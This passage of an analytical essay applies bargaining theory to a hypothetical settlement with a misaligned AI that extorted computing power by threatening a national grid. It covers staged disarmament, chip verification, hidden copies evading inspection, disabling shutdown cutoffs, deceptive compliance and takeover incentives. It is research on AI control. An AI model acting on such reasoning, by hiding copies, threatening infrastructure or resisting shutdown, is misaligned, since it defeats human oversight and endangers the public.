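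The AI has already used its hostages to get computers, and it could do so again. This is a good reason not to follow Schelling fully. Humans would want the retained threat to shrink eventually, even if it helped keep the peace in the meantime.

Cutting both arsenals can reduce the retaliation an attacker would face, as in the earlier example of missiles in silos. It can also make cheating more rewarding. Schelling supposes that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 400 missiles, the enemy must fire more than 800 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 200, the enemy needs only slightly more than 200. After an agreement to cut both arsenals from 400 to 200, either side could therefore destroy the other's ability to deter an attack by hiding a few extra missiles. Before the cut,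 it would have needed more than 400 extra.

Cuts could also leave humans with too few ways to stop a takeover. If they have ten independent cutoffs and the AI has a 50% chance of disabling each one, the chance that it disables all ten is about 0.1%. If they give up eight, the chance that it disables all the rest rises to 25%. A takeover would then be much more tempting, and humans would have more reason to use the remaining two cutoffs at the first alarm. Schelling (1960) argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents, and that a country with too few secure weapons has to decide in a hurry.

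### Ten small exchanges

Disarmament usually happens in stages so that neither side is ever too exposed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second might keep his money, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the million into small payments, each can test the other's good faith by risking only one small payment at a time, and stop as soon as the other cheats.

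Suppose each side in the settlement has ten units of attacking ability. Giving up a unit lowers its owner's payoff by 1, because the owner loses protection, and raises the other side's payoff by 3. If both sides give up all ten units at once, each gains 30 − 10 = 20. But a side that keeps its units while the other gives up all ten gains 30, so both have a reason to cheat.

Now suppose they exchange one unit at a time and stop for good if anyone cheats. A side that cheats in the first exchange gets 3 but gives up the whole bargain, worth 20. In the ninth exchange, it would get 3 by cheating and 4 by completing the last two exchanges honestly. Cheating brings more than honesty only in the tenth exchange, where a side gets 3 instead of 2. The victim of cheating also loses one unit instead of ten.

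The tenth exchange is the hardest because a side that cheats has no later exchange to lose. If both sides expect cheating in the tenth, the ninth becomes the last one that matters, and they have the same reason to cheat there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, so two perfectly calculating players would never start. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) finds the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma whose players take turns limiting how likely they are to attack.

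Their solution is to decide at random after each step whether disarmament continues, so that neither player knows which step is the last. The players also give up a fraction of what they have left at each turn, so they never run out. With costs and benefits in the same 1-to-3 ratio as above, players who halve their remaining ability at each turn will keep going as long as the chance of stopping after any step is at most one in three. They would take only three steps on average at one in three, but twenty at one in twenty, enough for each player to halve its ability ten times and keep about a thousandth of it.

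A real settlement wouldn't need a random draw if both sides didn't know how many further bargains they would want to make. Schelling similarly suggests that opponents leave some minor issues open for later negotiation. The AI and the humans might have trouble with this if they both knew that the engineers would finish securing the grid in June.

Deng and Conitzer also give an example in which two players disarm completely in two steps, because each keeps a painful way to retaliate. The first player gives up the option to exploit the second. If the second doesn't do the same, the first will choose a punishment that leaves both with 0.5 instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating. The second therefore gives up the option too, and neither then has a reason to use the punishment. This supports Schelling's order of disarmament. Humans could give up the remote cutoff while keeping a slow, damaging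 shutdown by hand, and the AI could give up its means of takeover while keeping the ability to cause a limited blackout.

The case for disarming in small steps depends on half the weapons being able to do about half the harm. If the AI has forty ways into the grid and needs only one, it can give up thirty-nine without reducing the threat, and giving up the last is as large a step as giving up all forty at once. It would be better to divide the threat according to the harm it could do, with the AI giving up its access to one region of the country at a time. For each region, it could show engineers how it gets in, and in return humans could remove the remote cutoff from one data centre.

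Some abilities are also hard to remove separately because they depend on the same resource. For example, the AI would use the same computers to prove theorems and to prepare a takeover. *Disarmament Games With Resource* models the removal of a resource, such as a piece of equipment, which rules out every strategy that depends on it. In the model, the two sides can again reach any desirable outcome if they can give up fractions of resources. If they can only give up whole resources, even working out whether disarmament can succeed may take an impractical amount of computation.

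### What each side could check

Small steps help only if each side can tell whether the other has taken them. The table lists four possible terms of a settlement.

| Term | What the other side can check | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reveals how it gets into one region's grid | Whether the weakness was real and the repair works | Another way into the same region |
| The AI moves its copies to declared data centres | The chips, power use and network traffic there | A copy somewhere else |
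| Humans remove a remote cutoff | Whether the equipment has gone | A second cutoff, or a switch further up the power line |
| Humans put a two-day delay on any shutdown order | Whether the delay works in a test | A way around it |

In every row, one side can show what it has given up but can't easily show that it has nothing similar left.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty dealt with a milder version of this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, agreeing to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country declared where its missiles were and let the other's inspectors count them, watch their destruction, and come back at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, because it made a permitted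 missile with a stage very similar to one from a banned missile.

The treaty let both countries keep the nuclear warheads from their missiles and the knowledge of how to make more missiles. Inspectors had to check only large metal objects, which came from a few factories and needed launchers and crews. A country that hid a few missiles would have had trouble testing them unnoticed. But the treaty didn't last. The inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, and the American withdrawal took effect in 2019.

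AI chips are the closest thing in the settlement to those missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think existing proposals could handle known and new chips, partly because so few companies make the most advanced ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

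Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. But the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, are still unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

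Inspectors could learn quite a lot at a declared data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible with current technology, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Instruments could fill some of the gaps. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which an AI would probably have to use to send a copy of itself elsewhere.

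Limiting connection speeds would also help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors do this to distinguish permitted uses of AI from prohibited training. A similar limit could hinder copying. A one-terabyte AI would need about nine days to copy itself out over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, though it might need less if it could compress itself.

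*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance that could each work largely independently. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but they would mostly help the AI check on humans, because a government planning a secret shutdown would have to involve engineers who might talk, while an AI planning a takeover might involve only its own copies.

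### Looking for a copy that may not exist

Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which is far more than the AI needs to maintain its threat. A stored copy uses no electricity and gives off no heat, and a password for a power company's control system would fit on a scrap of paper. But the AI needs chips to run a copy, so a good count of the world's chips could limit the computing power available to a hidden copy, even if nobody could rule out such a copy. Humans could then have some confidence that the AI wasn't preparing a takeover that required a large data centre, but much less confidence that it had lost its access to the grid.

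Suppose humans think there is a 50% chance that the AI has hidden a copy of itself. They search 90% of the machines where the copy might be and find nothing. If the AI chose the machine at random, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 9%. If the AI knew which machines they would search, it would have hidden the copy on one of the others, so the chance would still be 50%.

Inspection also creates a danger. Koopmanschap and Barten see it as an advantage that someone can cut the power to every chip in a monitored data centre from a single point. But an AI that had moved all its copies to such places would be easy to destroy as well as to check. Schelling noticed the same conflict with bombers. Hurricane winds had once grounded a large part of the American B-36 fleet, and it was much safer for the Soviet Union to know that this could happen than to know exactly when it had. Similarly,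 humans who could see all of the AI's backups would know when most of them were not working.

Inspectors could reduce this danger by counting copies without learning where they all are, but then they couldn't be sure they hadn't counted the same copy twice. Another option is to let the AI keep a few undeclared copies that are too small to attempt a takeover. Humans would have to accept that they couldn't check the size of those copies directly.

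Schelling points out that an inspection system can help an innocent party prove its innocence as well as catch a guilty one. Catching a cheat takes a long search for something he is trying to hide. After a false alarm, though, both sides may badly want to show that they aren't attacking, and they may have only minutes to do it. Schelling suggests building more inspection capacity than an agreement normally needs, so that the extra is available in a crisis. If a storm blacked out a city, for example, the AI could let inspectors see at once what its declared copies had been doing.

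Inspection would clear only the declared copies. It also wouldn't settle who should stand down first. In "Meteors, Mischief, and War", Schelling worries that each side might stay on high alert after an alarm because standing down would expose it to attack. He recommends that the two sides work out a joint timetable for standing down before any alarm occurs, so that it is already in place when they need it.

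### A shutdown that can be undone

There is a small precedent for the earlier suggestion that humans promise to store the AI after a shutdown and run it again later. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. One reason Anthropic gave in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

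Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company says it can't yet promise this for every model, because the expense grows with the number of models it runs.

In the earlier example, peace was worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.9 and being struck first −10, so a 1% chance of attack was enough to justify striking first. If the AI is certain that humans would restore it after a shutdown, being struck first might be worth only −1, and the AI could tolerate about a 9% chance of attack. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they would keep this promise, its average loss from being struck first is 5.5, and it can tolerate just a 1.8% chance. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the AI being nearly sure that it would be restored.

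Anthropic's commitment wouldn't provide that much assurance. It is a promise to keep the weights, not to run them, and it would last only as long as the company. Anthropic also made it to models that hadn't extorted anyone. Humans who had just shut down an extortionist might delete it unless an outside custodian held the weights. Storage would also do little for an AI that cared about a goal instead of its own survival. If it wanted to control the world's computers by 2040, being stored until then would be almost as bad as being deleted.

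Even so, the promise seems worth making because it would take few resources to keep. Humans would have to guard the stored weights against theft and against other copies of the AI that might try to release them.

### What if the AI is lying?

One objection is that humans who disarm lose their only protection against an AI that never meant to keep its word. Such an AI would welcome a staged exchange, because it could really give up one region of the grid after another and then attack once humans had removed enough of their cutoffs. The inspections might not catch it. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" warns that checks that can withstand a highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

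The strength of this objection depends on what humans give up. Suppose they are considering removing a fast cutoff. Removing it would lower the chance that an honest AI takes over out of fear from 10% to 1%, but raise the chance that a lying AI takes over from 20% to 50%. Humans should remove the cutoff only if they think the AI is less than about 23% likely to be lying. After an extortion, most people would probably put the chance higher than that.

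Suppose the cutoff is the kind described earlier, which an AI planning a takeover could disarm first. Removing it might raise a lying AI's chance of success only from 20% to 22%, while the risk from an honest AI would fall from 10% to 1%. Humans would do better to remove it unless they thought the AI was more than about 82% likely to be lying. They could safely give up equipment that works only in a surprise shutdown, while keeping defences that would still work after a takeover had begun, such as technicians who can disconnect a data centre by hand.

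Humans may not know which cutoffs the AI could disable, though, and they can't find out by asking it. An honest AI would want them to remove the cutoff that could most easily take it by surprise, but a lying AI would want them to remove the one it couldn't disable and would claim that this was the one it feared.

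## Can trade, legal rights or outside guarantors hold the settlement together?

Regular trade might make breaking the settlement a bad deal for the AI, in which case humans wouldn't have to work out whether it was lying. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale. If only one cheats, say by taking the goods without paying, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1.

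Two strangers who met only once would both expect to be cheated. Suppose instead that they can trade every month, and neither will ever again trust a partner who has cheated. Let d be the weight each puts on next month compared with this one. Honest trade brings 3 a month, which is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 a month afterwards, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). So honesty is better if d is above 0.5. At d = 0.9, for example, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14.

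The threat of losing future trade can deter cheating because the victim can later refuse to trade. Humans couldn't do this after a successful takeover. Trade can prevent a takeover only if it is worth more to the AI than attacking.

### Is trade worth more than conquest?

Salib and Goldstein think trade could hold the settlement together. In their model, trade gives each side a payoff of 3 per round, while attacking a peaceful opponent gives a one-time payoff of 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, the total from trade exceeds the payoff from attacking. They leave out discounting of future payoffs and say that including it would generally just mean trade needs more rounds to overtake the attack.

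For an impatient AI, though, even endless trade may not be enough. If d is 0.999, it is worth only 3,000, and it is worth more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. How patient this requires the AI to be depends on how often the two sides trade. The AI must value a reward a year away at about 80% of an immediate one if rounds are daily, and at more than 99% if they are monthly.

Trade looks better to the AI if an attack is risky. If a takeover has an even chance of success and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, an attempt is worth 2,500, so an AI with d = 0.999 would rather trade. The same would be true if an attack always worked but the AI lost half of what it won. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They think losing those chips would harm humans much less than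 it would harm an AI.

Even then, each side has to expect the other to trade. The game with trade is an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. They argue that cooperation is the natural choice because both sides gain so much more from it. But if trade is worth 5,001 and a surprise attack 5,000, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the side needs to be only about 17% sure. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a surprise attack.

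### What rights would change

Under present law, nobody has to keep a bargain with an AI, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. A buyer who took an AI's work without paying would then face a lawsuit, which in their example would cut the buyer's payoff from cheating from 5 to 2. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up.

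The grid settlement isn't a trade of this kind, because humans gave up computers and got back only the safety they had before the threat. The two sides would have to begin some real trade before either had much to lose by ending the relationship.

Rights would also give the AI something a court could take away. At present, a court can hardly punish an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off. If the AI owned computing time, a judge could fine it an hour's worth for causing a short outage and a year's worth for a long one. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, forbidding the AI, for example, to buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would base fines for breaching these duties on how much power the AI stood to gain, since many violations would do no immediate harm.

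The proposed legal rights for AIs don't include a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. Leaving these out makes sense for human safety, but spare copies are an AI's main protection against being shut down. An AI that accepted these terms would have to rely on the courts instead.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in places where the two groups had long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved people whose trading partners might soon be able to do without them.

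Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AIs rights early, while the AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate. Humans would seem much less sincere if they granted the same rights a week after an AI threatened to black out the country. Salib and Goldstein also expect that if AIs did something frightening enough, humans would unite against them despite any rights the AIs had.

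They also argue that contracts need protection against violence, because an offer to someone you can legally destroy is closer to a threat. The AI's retained threat creates the same problem for humans. A power company that bought software from the AI would have trouble telling whether it was buying freely or being extorted.

### An AI that doesn't need anyone

Salib and Goldstein exclude the most powerful AIs from their argument. An AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and had nothing to gain from trading with them, would have no reason to respect their rights or keep its contracts. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Even if it were better than people at every task, it might still pay them to look after its buildings so that it could spend its time on something more valuable.

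Mohseni replies that being useful isn't enough, because humans also have to be useful enough to earn what they need. Let x be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and γ the fraction that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them a share that large only if

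x < 1 − θ + γ.

Under an agreement, the AI works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x of the resources. Without one, it has all the resources but produces only θ and loses γ in the conflict. It therefore agrees only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which is the same condition.

Suppose AI has tripled what people can do with a given amount of resources, so that a third of the world's resources would leave them as well off as they were with all the resources before. The table shows the most that a completely indifferent AI would give them.

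| AI's output without humans (θ) | Output humans can destroy (γ) | Limit on the human share | Is a third possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 20% | No |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| 80% | 2% | 22% | No |

The last row shows how the third row changes if the AI's potential output grows tenfold while humans can still destroy only the same absolute amount. The most humans could get falls from 40% to 22%, which is less than the one-third they need.

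Satisfying the inequality makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. A very strong bargainer would pay humans only enough to keep them working or to keep them from fighting. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for his model. The AI's dependence left room for a mutually beneficial bargain in 62% of them, but an indifferent AI agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't forecasts.

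A settlement can also be peaceful but bad for humans. In the second row, if the AI offers 15% of the resources, humans get a payoff of 0.36 on Mohseni's scale, compared with 0.63 before AI. If a conflict would halve their pre-AI payoff, they would get 0.32 by fighting, so they should accept. The AI also does better by making the offer than by fighting. The bargain could last for years, with people living much worse than their parents had.

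Mohseni applies this to legal rights as well. Once an AI no longer needs people, only another AI or some constraint inside the AI itself could make it respect their property. Either way, humans would depend on an AI being aligned. He compares the position of humans with that of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

I think this is right about an AI that has stopped needing humans, but Salib and Goldstein concede that case. The remaining dispute is over how long an AI would take to reach that point. Trade could hold the settlement together for long enough to matter if it took fifty years, but if it took two, the AI might stop needing humans before engineers had finished repairing the grid.

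### Paying AIs to come forward

Other proposals involve paying a misaligned AI before it becomes dangerous. In *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) suggest that developers offer to pay schemers (AIs that secretly work against their developers) to admit they are misaligned and agree to help. They doubt that an AI with a good chance of taking over would accept. A weaker one might, because keeping its misalignment secret may not get it anything better.

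Redwood Research illustrates this with an imaginary AI called CoCo-Q, which automates software engineering in March 2028. It is misaligned but never finds a promising opportunity to take over, so nobody discovers the misalignment. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. If the company had made a deal with CoCo-Q, it might have learned enough to avoid deploying the successor.

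CoCo-Q would have to believe that the company would pay. Finnveden (2025) points out in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that AIs are badly placed to judge this because humans have so much control over them. Developers also routinely lie to AIs in safety tests, so an AI that receives a generous offer might reasonably take it for another test.

Finnveden's remedy is for companies to say publicly when they intend to be honest with AIs, an idea that Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops. He also suggests that companies make a general promise to compensate AIs. If an AI does something that it reasonably thinks will help humans and hurt itself, and the company finds out later, the company would try to share enough of the benefit that the AI doesn't regret it. But *Being honest with AIs* says this compensation would probably need a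 cap, because a company couldn't repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

An independent foundation could hold the payment, so that the AI wouldn't have to trust the company. The two sides could also avoid long promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon and check. In the grid settlement, humans might hand over a month's computing time when the AI shows engineers how it gets into one region's network.

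In some respects, the AI in our example is easier to convince than CoCo-Q. It is already running outside the laboratory, where it can read the news and many other sources that its developers don't control. Faking all of them would be hard. The AI also has much less need to hide its misalignment, since the threat has already revealed it.

The greater problem is that the settlement pays an AI for making a threat, whereas Stastny and colleagues want to pay an AI for giving up a secret it could have kept. Other AIs may learn from the settlement. Suppose an AI gains 10 if humans give in to its threat and loses 5 if they refuse and shut it down. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that they will give in, the threat is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and humans would have to pay it more than 4 to come forward instead. If a known settlement raises the chance to 80%, the threat is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so every honest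 deal becomes more expensive.

Payments could also encourage AIs to exaggerate. A reader of Redwood Research's blog worries that an AI might try to get a better deal by lying about how dangerous its successor will be. Humans would need a way to check a confession before paying for it, and they would need to base the payment on how useful the evidence is rather than how frightening the confession sounds.

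After the settlement, humans could try to separate trade from extortion by offering the AI new computers only in exchange for new work, and nothing more for leaving the grid alone. They could also offer better terms to AIs that had never threatened anyone. This wouldn't undo what the first AI gained from its threat, but it would give the next AI a reason to ask for what it wants without making threats.

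### A hostage settlement that held

Outside guarantors have made an extorted bargain work before. In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. The United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Neither government wanted to carry out its side of a deal first, so Algeria carried messages between them, and in the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 each made its promises to Algeria instead of to the other.

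The United States moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian money into an Algerian account at the Bank of England. Algeria was to release the money once it had confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. Neither country could therefore get what it had been promised without keeping its own side of the deal. Iran received less than $3 billion at this stage, because the rest went to repay its bank loans or stayed in reserve for disputed ones.

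The Accords also sent most American claims against Iran to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and the other three came from neither country. $1 billion of Iranian money went into a separate account to pay successful American claimants, and Iran agreed to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The claimants eventually received more than $2 billion.

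Some Americans didn't want to give up their lawsuits. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it money, challenged the president's power to suspend its claim and release the Iranian assets it hoped to collect from. The Supreme Court ruled against the firm in July 1981. By then Ronald Reagan was president. His administration said it wouldn't have negotiated with Iran for the hostages, but it carried out the agreement.

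So a democracy kept a bargain it had made under pressure, despite a change of government and a challenge in its own courts. This is a better outcome than the earlier doubts about promises made under threat would suggest. But the hostages were home by then, and Iran couldn't threaten them again, whereas the AI would still have its threat.

The Accords did much less to secure promises about future behaviour, the part of the bargain that resembles a promise never to shut down the AI. The United States also pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, politically or militarily. Iran later accused it before the tribunal of breaking that pledge, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

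### Who could be Algeria?

A third country could hold some of the AI's computing time and release part of it for each week that the grid stayed up. Neither side should be able to pressure that country easily, which rules out any country whose own grid the AI could black out and any close ally that would do whatever the host government asked. A rival that would welcome the power cuts would also be unsuitable, so there may be few candidates.

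The custodian would also have to keep the AI out of its computers. The Bank of England didn't have to worry that Iran would break in and move the money, but an AI that got into a national grid might also get into a data centre abroad.

A tribunal could decide who had caused an outage. The AI might deposit 10 units of computing time with a third country to pay for any damage, and top up the deposit after each claim, as Iran had to do with the account that paid awards from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Suppose a small breach were worth 5 units to the AI, and it would forfeit the whole deposit if blamed. If the tribunal had an 80% chance of correctly blaming it, the AI would forfeit 8 units on average, more than it gained. At 40% it would forfeit only 4, so it would benefit from cheating. The deposit could deter a ten-minute blackout, but an AI that expected to take over the country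 holding the deposit too wouldn't care about losing it.

It isn't clear who would choose the AI's share of the judges. The AI could name people it trusted, but others might suspect it had bribed or threatened them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes hypothetical AI tools for arbitration. Such a tool might read the grid's records much faster than a human judge could, but it would have to be independent of the AI it was judging.

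A court would have the most familiar job, which is handling lawsuits that threaten the settlement. The company that owns the data centre might sue to get its computers back, as Dames & Moore sued over the Iranian assets. To protect the AI against this one kind of breach, a legislature could pass a law in advance that suspends such claims and compensates the company.

### Promises that a program can check

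AIs might not need a guarantor if they could read each other's promises directly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that bargain by choosing programs. Each program determines what an AI will demand and what it will do if the two fail to agree, and can take the other AI's program into account.

Suppose both sides in a prisoner's dilemma use this program: "Keep the peace if the other side's program is identical to this one, and otherwise attack." The programs are identical, so both sides keep the peace. If one side switched to a program that always attacks, the other would attack too. With Salib and Goldstein's original payoffs, the side that switched would get 1,000 instead of 3,000, so neither would switch, even without a court or a second round.

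Humans can't show anyone a program that determines what they will do. DiGiovanni describes commitments based on such programs as possibly "unavailable to humans" and models a bargain between two AIs. A government could put a computer in charge of the remote cutoff and let the AI inspect its code, but officials could still send someone to cut the cable. The AI might be able to show that one copy of itself was running a peaceful program, but humans would still wonder whether the other copies were too.

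DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. Neither assumption holds for the settlement. Even with them, he doesn't expect the AIs to always agree. If one locks in a demand for 50% of the resources and the other for 70%, they may have to carry out their threats.

An AI might avoid learning about the other side's commitments so that they can't influence it. This could undermine any human plan to refuse all future extortion. A law against paying deters an AI only if the AI learns of the law before it commits itself. Otherwise, humans may be bound to refuse a demand that the AI is already committed to enforcing.

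The Center on Long-Term Risk also has a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how two sides bargain that leave neither worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. It worries that AIs or the people working with them will make irreversible commitments that rule out such changes, and it plans to test whether current models favour such commitments. For the grid settlement, a modest version might be safer than a complete program. Each side could commit to waiting an hour after any alarm and leave everything else open to negotiation.

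### Letting the AI leave

If neither side can trust the other, they could instead move apart. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that an advanced AI may not need Earth in the long run. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space has far more energy and material. An AI could cooperate with humans while it built an industrial base on Mars, for example, and gradually stop depending on them.

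Potapov relates this to Saklakov's model, in which the AI weighs its monthly risk of shutdown against what it would lose by attempting a takeover. The risk would fall as the AI moved its equipment out of human reach. The AI would also lose more than usual by attempting a takeover, because the attempt could cut it off from the factories supplying the project. Both changes should make the AI more willing to wait.

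He doesn't calculate the effect, but we can with Saklakov's formula. Take an AI with g = 0.99 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown each month. If the risk lasts forever, the AI should take over unless it would lose at least 48.75 months' reward by doing so. The threshold falls to about 8 months' reward if the AI could get completely out of reach in ten months, about 31 if that took fifty months, and about 48 if it took twenty years.

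So the plan helps a lot if the AI can leave soon, but hardly at all otherwise. Potapov expects a project like this to take several decades to a century, even with much better robots. At a 1% monthly risk of shutdown, the AI would have only about a 9% chance of lasting twenty years. Humans would first have to make that risk very low, and if the AI believed they had, it would have much less need to leave.

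The departure would shift a lot of power from humans to the AI, because they could no longer shut it down and it would no longer need them. In Mohseni's inequality, θ would approach 1 and γ would approach 0, so an indifferent AI would give them almost nothing. He agrees that this does no harm if the AI takes nothing from them. But an AI with unlimited ambitions might eventually want Earth's resources too, and by then it could control most of the solar system's industry. Humans who foresaw this might attack before the first launch.

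Potapov admits that humans may be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't attack later. Distance wouldn't remove the threat the AI retains either. A radio signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, which would make a remote attack on the grid awkward, but the AI could leave a copy of itself on Earth.
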